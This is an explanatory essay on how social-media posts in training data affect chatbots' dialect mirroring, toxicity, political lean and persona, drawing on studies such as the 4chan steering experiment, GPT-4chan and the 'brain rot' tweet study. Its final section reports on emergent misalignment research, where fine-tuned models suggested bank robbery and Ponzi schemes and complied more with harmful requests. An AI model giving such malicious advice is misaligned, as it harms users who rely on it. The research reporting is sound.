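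On a social platform, a chatbot's first reply matters most because a user who tags it in a thread often gets only one or two replies. If GPT-4o is typical, a chatbot can adapt to the user about as much in that first reply as it would in a long private conversation.

### Where chat models keep their own style

Few readers would notice a model matching someone's use of articles and pronouns. Dialect and slang are much more conspicuous, and there most of the evidence suggests that models keep their own style. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, and eight widely spoken varieties not regarded as standard. The models defaulted to standard English in reply.

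Although the models kept to standard English, native speakers rated their replies to the other eight varieties 19 percent worse for stereotyping, 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 15 percent worse for condescension than their replies to standard English. When the researchers told the models to imitate the user's way of writing, the replies showed poorer understanding of the message and were especially prone to stereotyping. In accommodation theory, this would count as overaccommodation, like the nurses' baby talk. Models from the same families adapted readily to their users' function words in the ChatGPT logs, so a model can adapt to one feature of a user's style but not another.

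*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on five newer chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several of these already have successors, but this is the closest available test of current systems. The researchers took 287 requests and produced versions of each in standard American English, informal English, formal English and several other varieties. They divided the difference between a chatbot's replies to two versions by the difference between the versions themselves. For example, if an informal request has 20 more informal features than its standard version, and the reply to it has 1 more than the reply to the standard version, the ratio is 1/20, or 0.05. The ratio is 1 if the chatbot fully mirrors the difference and 0 if its replies are identical. Phrases copied from the request did not count, so restating the question could not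 raise the ratio.

The ratio was at most 0.053 for informal English and at most 0.009 for African American English in all five chatbots. The chatbots adopted British spelling to some extent, with ratios between 0.089 and 0.207. The ratios for Nigerian Pidgin were surprisingly high, at 0.116 to 0.502. The chatbots may treat it as a separate language and therefore reply in it.

Post-training accounts for part of this reserve. In the open model OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. When both models used the same chat format, the ratio for informal English was 0.413 in the base model and 0.009 in the finished one. The finished model therefore hardly adapted to informal requests, though it still adapted to formal ones, with a ratio of 0.141.

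The finished OLMo model can use features of African American English but rarely does so unless asked. When told to answer in the variety, it used these features at 57 percent of the rate found in authentic text. Without that instruction, the figure was under 1 percent. The base model had also barely mirrored the variety's grammar, so post-training was not the only source of the preference for standard English.

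Kou and colleagues also found signs that training treats varieties of English unequally even when the replies look the same. They measured how preference training changed the probability of two versions of a reply, one matching the user's variety and one in standard English. After they adjusted for how likely each version was before this training, it favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten open model lineages they studied. People similarly tend to converge toward prestigious ways of speaking, but prestige may not be the cause here, because the comparison sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary. The researchers also chose the paired test after registering their plans, and the planned analysis gave a clear result in only two of the ten lineages.

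The requests were somewhat artificial because software rules had converted them into each variety without matching how often real speakers use its features. Each was also a single message with no surrounding thread. The low ratios may not hold when a chatbot has twenty slangy posts in its context, or when its developer explicitly asks it to mirror users, as xAI did with Grok.

### How mirroring can look like a change in the model

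Even modest mirroring can make a chatbot seem to have absorbed a platform's culture. Imagine a chatbot that uses slang in 40 percent of its replies to slangy messages and in 5 percent of its replies to plain ones. A company puts it on two platforms without changing its weights or its instructions. On a gaming forum, 70 percent of the messages it receives are slangy, so the share of its replies containing slang is

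0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%

On a site for accountants, where only 10 percent of messages are slangy, the share is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

The chatbot would give a slangy answer to a plain question in a new conversation 5 percent of the time on either platform. Slangy replies would still be more than three times as common on the gaming forum overall, so someone who read only the replies might well conclude that the forum had changed the chatbot. If gamers took over the accountants' site, the chatbot's average there would rise from 8.5 to 29.5 percent without any update. The same arithmetic applies to hostility, or to agreeing with whatever the user has just claimed.

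An average can also hide a lasting change. Suppose the company retrains the gaming version on forum posts, and its use of slang in replies to plain messages rises from 5 to 20 percent. The share of all its replies that use slang rises only from 29.5 to 34 percent, because most messages on the forum were already slangy. A small shift in who was posting could cause the same rise, so the change is much easier to see in the replies to plain messages alone.

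The average also depends on who talks to the chatbot. If people mostly tag it during arguments, its replies will reflect how people argue, which may be quite unlike the platform's usual conversation.

Mirroring explains less when a chatbot mirrors weakly, and the chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested mirrored far more weakly than the invented one above. At their highest ratio for informal English, 0.053, a platform whose messages were 40 points more informal than standard English would get replies only about 2 points more informal. If a chatbot like those sounds strongly like its platform, most of the resemblance probably comes from the rest of the thread, the developer's instructions or the model's training, rather than from its response to the latest message.

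## Platform text in pretraining

If training makes a chatbot sound like its platform, the influence may begin in pretraining. The owners of X, Facebook and Instagram now confirm that they train models on posts from those platforms, but they don't disclose what share of the training text those posts make up.

### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (8 July 2026) lists social media posts alongside scientific text, legal documents and source code in a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens. xAI doesn't say what share of the corpus the posts make up. It says it filtered the data for quality and safety and doesn't train on posts from X users who have opted out.

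*Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from the company now called SpacexAI, lists "X social media posts" and mentions X among the kinds of site that "may" account for the largest share of crawled content. SpacexAI updated the summary on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6, but it still gives no figure. Grok 4.6 is Grok 4.5 with more post-training, so new posts in pretraining cannot explain any difference in manner between the two versions.

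Grok was not always pretrained on X posts. In July 2024, Thurrott (2024) quoted a help page on which X said that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data". By then xAI had begun to train on public posts, and MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) noted that X had changed its wording within the past month. The first versions of Grok therefore can't have picked up their manner from X posts in pretraining, except from posts that other websites had copied. One reason X now gives for sharing posts with xAI is to "Develop Grok's sense of humor and wit".

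Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark lists publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts among the training data. It gives the size of the text corpus as more than 10 trillion tokens, but not the share that comes from these posts. On a separate page about its training data, Meta says that public content from its products helps models behave in a way "aligned with people's expectations". Meta therefore seems to want its models to become somewhat more like its users, though a model would learn very different things from a photo caption than from a furious comment thread.

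The companies that pay for Reddit's data disclose less. The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%* reports that Reddit has licensing deals with Google and OpenAI, and the Columbia Journalism Review cites an estimate that Google pays about $60 million a year for access to training data. Yet OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions only "community and general-interest sites" and unnamed partnerships. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), covering the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes educational, government, legal and research websites. Neither company names Reddit, so a reader could wrongly conclude that these models learned from no forum discussions.

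The law's main purpose helps explain the gaps. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are supposed to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. People can check whether a company used their posts without knowing a percentage, but a study of persona needs one. The size bands don't help either. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the top band has no upper limit, so Grok 4.5 shares it with an open model of three billion parameters. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the summaries from A+ to F, gave Grok 4.5 a C for both transparency and usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

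### Why the share matters, and what filters remove

If a platform's posts make up 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus, they amount to 10 billion tokens. A model could still learn from them how the platform's users write, but they would be a minor influence on how it writes by default. At 10 percent, or a trillion tokens, the posts might supply much of what the model knows about informal conversation.

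Even a small share of the pretraining text can be large compared with post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 7B used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training. A platform that supplied one percent of the pretraining text would have contributed 59 billion tokens, more than all of the post-training. But each post-training token probably has more effect on the assistant's character, because post-training comes last and uses examples chosen to shape how the model answers.

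The share of posts a company collects can also differ greatly from the share it trains on. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, started with 1.6 trillion tokens of web text. They cut this to 200 billion by applying simple cleaning rules and removing duplicates, then tested two popular quality filters on what remained. FineWeb-Edu is a small classifier trained to predict another model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext scores text higher if it resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, so it favours writing that sounds a bit like a chatbot.

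A thread of insults would probably fail both tests, while a careful answer on a help forum might pass. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of page types that would most improve a model's results on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions. The best mix contained more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Filtering can therefore keep one of a platform's discourse cultures and discard another.

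Selection may also remove short posts more often than longer text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of 9.67 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The developers used 3.15 billion of these pages in the final mix. Pages averaged about 840 tokens in the pool and about 1,430 in the mix. A single post is far shorter than either average, although a developer can join posts into threads before filtering.

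Users' approval can influence this selection too. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the code in OLMo 2's training data came only from projects with at least two "stars", which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. X may share engagement data such as reposts with xAI, so xAI could also select posts by popularity, but it hasn't disclosed whether it does.

Developers also commonly filter out toxic text. In a consumer FAQ, xAI (2025) mentions removing violent content before training. No developer has published how many of a platform's posts remain after filtering. The platform text that reaches the model is probably more polite and informative than what users typically see.

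### Adding 4chan to the mix

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether removing toxic posts makes for a politer assistant. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and toxic text from the message board 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each mix. The 4chan text was there from the start of training, whereas GPT-4chan and the Twitter "brain rot" study further trained existing models on posts.

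The base models wrote more toxic text as the proportion of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose, up to 20 percent. But they also became better at distinguishing toxic from harmless text, which Li and colleagues expected would make the toxicity easier to remove.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions in which to store them. If each concept is a direction in the model's internal space, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

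*E*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it is the same as another direction or exactly opposite to it.

Three concepts can be represented as lines in a two-dimensional space. If the lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If two lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third concept's entanglement falls to cos 80°, or about 0.17, while that of the other two rises to cos 20°, or about 0.94. Changing either of those two concepts also disturbs the other. If a model has rarely encountered toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with that of a common and useful concept, so pushing the model away from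 toxicity would damage that concept too.

Li and colleagues first checked this idea in a tiny model that had to store twelve patterns in four dimensions. With *N* patterns in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

which is about 0.43 in this case. In practice, the average for well-represented patterns was around 0.8. The patterns that were scarce in the training data started out more entangled than that, and approached the average as the researchers added examples of them.

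In the larger models, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of the 384 attention heads, which are small components of the model, to see how well the head's activity distinguished toxic from harmless text. When 4chan text made up 25 percent of the training data, the classifiers were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than when there was none. However, the number of highly accurate heads also grew, and steering uses those heads.

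The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activity of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity each time the model writes a word, without changing the weights. Li and colleagues compared steering at three strengths against a written instruction to be respectful and two common kinds of post-training. The toxicity scores below, for the prompt sets ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective API, an automated rating tool. The loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, so a rise means the model lost some general ability.

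| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
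| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model pretrained on 10 percent 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic with every correction method. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10 percent of the training data. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

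The advantage of the 4chan text is smaller than a row-by-row comparison suggests, because medium and strong steering raised the loss more in the model trained on it. It is fairer to compare models with similar loss, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The evidence from preference training is more convincing, since toxicity fell a great deal on both tests with almost no extra loss, and preference training is closer to what developers do to finished assistants. Supervised fine-tuning gained little from the 4chan text.

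The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity, because the models given 4chan data were trained on more text overall, and much of the added text was informal conversation. A comparison with models given the same amount of polite forum discussion would show whether the abuse itself helped. It is also unclear whether humour or political judgements would respond the same way as toxicity.

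One can't predict an assistant's manners from the worst platform text in its training data. Rude posts may be useful to a developer who wants a civil assistant. Developers could presumably also steer the model toward mockery, although Li and colleagues did not try this.

### Political leanings from Reddit and the news

Judgements are harder to measure than rudeness. Feng, Park and colleagues made an influential early attempt in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news; left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums; and Reddit forums that were not about politics. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, so any effect would have to come from fairly civil text.

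They then gave the models the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people on economic and social scales from −10 to 10. RoBERTa isn't designed to write responses, so the researchers had it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a short response, and the researchers used another model to classify whether the response expressed agreement.

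Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts (negative scores are more liberal). Most shifts were far smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. On the economic scale, news had the larger effect, at 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. More text and more training did not push the model to the extremes.

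Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same data for each. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.84 on hate speech against Black people and 85.13 on hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.03 and 86.86. The gaps are less than two points, but they show that some of the forums' influence survived fine-tuning.

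The test is crude, because a shift from mild agreement to mild disagreement in a fill-in-the-blank exercise may correspond to a small change in word probabilities. Feng and colleagues also added partisan text to finished models, so their experiment tests continued pretraining. In ordinary pretraining, left-leaning and right-leaning posts are mixed together with everything else.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used a different method to study that ordinary mixture. They sampled the training data of three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side, and left-leaning ones were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. They then asked the models about 239 policy statements, such as whether childcare should be free, and varied the wording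 to get 2,160 answers for each statement. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data (*r* = 0.88). The correlation was already present in most of the base models and persisted after post-training.

This fits the results from Feng and colleagues but doesn't replicate them. All the pretraining collections expressed similar positions, so the study couldn't show that a model trained on different text would have answered differently. It also didn't isolate posts from any platform.

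### A range of voices or a default lean

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects a character that the model already learned in pretraining. If so, a platform's posts would add to the range of characters available, and the developer would decide which one the assistant uses. The opposing claim is that the posts also bias the model, and that the assistant keeps this bias wherever post-training doesn't correct it.

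Both can be true. One can picture a model's replies as a weighted mixture of voices:

*p*(*y* | *c*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>(*c*) *p*<sub>k</sub>(*y* | *c*)

In this formula, *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that voice *k* would give reply *y* in context *c*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that voice. Pretraining supplies the voices and their initial weights, and post-training changes the weights. Suppose hostile voices have an initial weight of 10 percent when someone asks a neutral question, and post-training divides their odds by 50. The odds fall from 1:9 to 1:450, so about 0.2 percent of replies are hostile. With an initial weight of 20 percent, the odds would fall from 1:4 to 1:200, and about 0.5 percent of replies would be hostile. Users would find both assistants polite, but the second would be hostile more than twice as often.

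Real post-training is less regular than this. In the 4chan experiment, the model pretrained with added toxic text was less toxic after preference training than the model pretrained on clean data. The pretraining data therefore also affected how well preference training reduced toxicity. That result favours selection, at least for rudeness, which developers deliberately train against.

The evidence that a lean lasts is stronger for judgements. The hate-speech detectors kept some of their forums' leanings after identical fine-tuning, and the moral reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted throughout pretraining changed how the finished assistants ranked values. But post-training can also add a lean. In the supervised fine-tuning data that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, a far bigger imbalance than in the pretraining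 data. A platform's influence on judgements is therefore most likely to last on questions that its users discuss a lot and post-training doesn't cover.

### From small models to large ones

Small models are useful because researchers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which nobody outside SpacexAI can do with Grok. Experiments on small models can show that a kind of text causes an effect, and sometimes how, but they are much less reliable for estimating the effect's size. The models in the 4chan experiment trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, while *OLMo-Detect* gives 4 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Grok 4.5 trained on at least 390 times as much text as the 4chan models.

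The best proportion of 4chan text in the experiment, 10 percent, may not carry over to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The experiment used roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text, which would be only 0.02 percent of that corpus. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text to form a clear concept of toxicity, a large corpus may contain enough even after filtering, in which case adding more would only make the base model ruder. If the proportion matters instead, the developer would need about a trillion tokens of 4chan text. Li and colleagues increased the amount and the proportion together, so their results fit either explanation.

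Larger models also have more dimensions for keeping concepts apart. When there are far more concepts than dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least about 1/√*M*, where *M* is the number of dimensions. This limit is about 0.03 for the 4chan models, which have 1,024 dimensions, and would be half that with four times as many. Real models may not come close to the limit, but if concepts are less entangled in larger models, those models would benefit less from extra toxic text.

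SpacexAI could learn a good deal about its platform's influence by training two small models that differ only in whether their data includes X posts. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in less than 12 hours on 16 chips.

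## What fine-tuning on social-media posts does to a model's character

Researchers have fine-tuned several open models on posts from social platforms. The models changed a good deal, but they did not always end up talking more like the platform's users.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a version of the open model GPT-J. He had fine-tuned it for one epoch, a single pass through the data, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Bots running the model then wrote more than 30,000 posts on /pol/ within a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). Users were confused at first but recognized the bots by how often they posted.

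Kilcher said the model had captured "the mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever" in most of the board's posts. But GPT-J was a base model, so it had no assistant character for the posts to change, and it could probably have continued a /pol/ thread in a similar tone before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning made that tone its default. Li and colleagues trained their models toward politeness after pretraining them partly on 4chan text, but nobody did this with Kilcher's model.

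Kilcher reported in the *GPT-4chan* model card that the model beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient's article explains why this need not mean that the model was more truthful. On the multiple-choice version, all three models scored worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions. Suppose each question has four options, so that guessing scores 25 percent, and a model that has learned many misconceptions scores 20. If fine-tuning makes it forget half of them, its score should rise to about 22.5 percent even though it has learned nothing true. Training GPT-J on random strings might have raised its score even more.

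GPT-4chan also scored higher when it had to write its own answers. But the benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false claims, so an irrelevant reply can pass.

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite change in a stronger model. The assistant Qwen2.5-14B scored 36.6 percent on the multiple-choice test before fine-tuning on about 232,000 Reddit posts, and about 21 percent afterwards. Both results make sense if training on posts mainly makes a model guess more, since that would raise a score that started below chance and lower one that started above it.

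### Training on short, popular tweets

The most detailed experiment on finished assistants is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* by Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025). "Brain rot" is slang for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people. The researchers took a million public Twitter posts and defined "junk" posts in two ways.

One definition of junk was based on engagement and length. Junk tweets had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total and were shorter than 30 tokens, while control tweets had none and were longer than 100 tokens. The other definition was based on content, with GPT-4o-mini sorting tweets into junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, and high-quality posts that were accurate or well reasoned. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76 percent of the time.

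Xing and colleagues trained four assistants on these tweets: Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each training set had about 1.22 million tokens, and the models went through it three times. Next-word training on tweets damages a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers gave every model a second round of instruction tuning on 5,000 general requests and answers from the Alpaca dataset. They gave the original models the same tuning to make the comparison fair.

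The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with the engagement definition. In the reasoning test, the model had to work through school science questions step by step. In the long-text test, it had to find or combine information in about 4,000 tokens of text. The harm score comes from a benchmark of harmful requests, and a higher score means the model complied more.

| Score (0–100) | Original | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
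|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harm | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

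Reasoning got worse with every increase in the share of junk. The harm score jumped once junk made up half of the tweets and then stayed about the same. Sorting the tweets by content had weaker effects. The reasoning score fell to 67.7 when all the tweets were junk, but a mixture with only 20 percent high-quality tweets brought it back to 77.6.

Many of the reasoning errors came from skipped steps. After training on short, popular tweets, Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and it answered about three-quarters of those without any reasoning. After training on tweets chosen only for being short, it got 402 wrong and answered about 30 percent of those without any reasoning.

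Popularity mattered as well as length. On its own, it lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with its control, while shortness alone lowered it by 10. Shortness had the larger effect on harmful requests, raising the harm score by 28.6 points, while popularity raised it by 6.4. Popular tweets may have been worse for reasoning because they leave out the steps of an argument, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The short, popular tweets were also angrier and more negative on average than the long, unpopular ones.

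The size of these effects depends on the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) as well as on the posts. At a tenth of the original rate, the gap between the junk and control models on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the original rate, even the control model scored only 40.3.

### Junk, tweets or retraining

Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, and to 39.7 after training on the control tweets. Training without any junk therefore produced a rise of 37.5 points, slightly more than half of the 73.5-point rise with junk, so at most the remaining 36 points can be attributed to engagement junk in particular. The high-quality tweets from the content sorting also raised the score, to 25.8.

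Separating the effect of tweets from the effect of retraining in general requires a model that went through the same procedure with other text. Xing and colleagues applied the procedure to C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and to a random sample of tweets. They reported scores for ability and safety but not for personality.

| Score for Llama 3 8B | Original | Web pages | Long, unpopular tweets | Random tweets | Short, popular tweets |
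|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Harm | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

How much of the harm comes from junk tweets, tweets in general, or retraining itself differs by test. Random tweets were no worse for step-by-step reasoning than ordinary web pages, so about half of the 20-point loss after training on junk tweets could be due to retraining on almost any raw text. On long texts, the model lost only 3.6 points after training on web pages but 17.5 after training on random tweets, so most of the loss seems to come from tweets in general, probably because they are short. For harmful requests, retraining on web pages accounts for about half of the rise in compliance, random tweets add more, and junk tweets add a little beyond that.

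There is no comparable figure for psychopathy. If web pages also raised the score to 39.7, the first half of the increase would not be evidence of anything specific to Twitter. This is plausible because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which may have kept the original score at 2.2.

The result looks less general when the other three models are included. In Qwen2.5 7B, the psychopathy score was 0.5 in the original model, 0.3 after the control tweets and 1.1 after engagement junk. The corresponding scores were 9.5, 4.4 and 12.2 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 21.5, 0.8 and 2.1 in Qwen3 4B, where training on either kind of tweet lowered the score. Junk gave a higher score than the control in all four models, but by 36 points in Llama and by less than 8 in each of the others.

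Xing and colleagues summarise the results from the four models with Hedges' *g*, which divides the average difference between junk and control by the spread among models and corrects for the small sample. They call an effect above 0.3 non-trivial, which means the difference is more than about a third of that spread. With only four models, a very large change in one can dominate the average. Agreeableness changed more consistently, and was lower after training on junk tweets than on control tweets in every model, by 11 points in Llama and by 2 to 3 points in the others.

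Several traits did not rise or fall steadily as the share of junk increased. Llama's psychopathy score dropped by about 10 points when the share of engagement junk went from 20 to 50 percent, then rose by almost 45 points at 80 percent. When junk was defined by content, the scores from no junk to all junk were 25.8, 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1. It is hard to see why a mixture of 80 percent junk would make a model less psychopathic than either pure set. Llama's openness score also fell and then recovered as engagement junk increased, and its conscientiousness hardly changed. These irregularities suggest a difference of 10 or even 20 points on a single trait may be noise.

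### What a multiple-choice personality test can show

The personality scores come from TRAIT, a test in which the model is given a concrete situation and chooses what to do. Xing and colleagues argue that it is better than a questionnaire in which a model describes itself, because it requires a decision and because its developers found it robust to changes in prompt wording. They have good reason to avoid self-description, since *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' accounts of their own personality don't match how they behave.

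But choosing an option is different from writing a reply. A question might ask whether to help a colleague who has made a mistake, report them, ignore the mistake or use it against them. A model may choose to use it against them but write kindly to a user who describes the same situation, or choose to help but write something contemptuous. The test measures which answers a model tends to select, and that tendency may or may not show up in what it writes on a platform.

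Loss of ability can also change the scores. If half of the options on a trait's questions count toward that trait, a model that guesses will score about 50. Llama's rise from 2.2 to 39.7 is toward 50, so some of it may come from the model understanding the questions less well. But guessing can't explain 75.7, and the control model kept its agreeableness score at 75.3, so it was evidently not guessing on everything. Some of Qwen3 4B's original scores, such as 55.9 for agreeableness and 53.1 for conscientiousness, are close enough to 50 to suggest guessing. Its apparent improvement after training on tweets may only mean that it had started to answer the questions properly.

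Much better evidence about persona would come from having people rate a sample of open-ended replies to ordinary users without knowing which model wrote them. The brain rot study has no such ratings.

### How much of the change is reversible

Further training can undo some of these changes. Xing and colleagues tuned the junk-trained Llama on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning, 9 points below it on long texts, and 17.4 points above it on harm. Compared with the results after the usual 5,000 examples, the gap had shrunk by more than half on long texts but by less than 3 of 20 points on reasoning. Training on more web pages helped less than instruction tuning did.

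They conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. That is probably too strong, because Alpaca is a poor substitute for the original Llama's post-training. Alpaca's answers are mostly short, so they may not teach a model to reason step by step again. Another result suggests that the model kept some of this ability. When GPT-4o-mini pointed out errors in its reasoning, the model could revise its answers, and after six rounds it skipped steps about as rarely as the original. Criticising its own answers did not help. The recovery tests covered only reasoning, long texts and safety, so it is unknown whether more tuning would also lower the psychopathy score.

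### How narrow training can move a whole character

Tweets don't teach a model how to answer a personality test, so if the traits really changed, training on one kind of text must have altered how the model behaves in quite different situations. The clearest case of this is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

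*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, money and cars. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many features that are easier to interpret. One especially important feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed most of the malice. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm or satire. This matters for social media because it suggests that models represent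 a mocking tone and malicious advice in related ways.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual explanation. Insecure code is more consistent with a malicious, subversive or sarcastic character than with a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model toward such characters. Suppose that, in the mixture of voices described earlier, the assistant has a weight of 98 percent and a malicious voice has 2 percent, and the malicious voice is 20 times as likely to give a certain piece of bad advice. If training on that advice updated the weights by Bayes' rule, the odds for the malicious voice would rise from 2:98 to 40:98, which is a weight of about 29 percent. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it pushes in the same direction. The malicious voice's higher weight would then affect replies on every topic.

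Human-written text has so far been a poor trigger for emergent misalignment, which weakens this explanation of Llama's psychopathy score. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written answers and code, some of them faulty. When they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The remaining bad answers were more odd than evil. For example, a model trained on harmless Python code advised a user whose neighbour kept walking on the lawn to ask politely, then put up a sign, and finally urinate on the lawn every morning.

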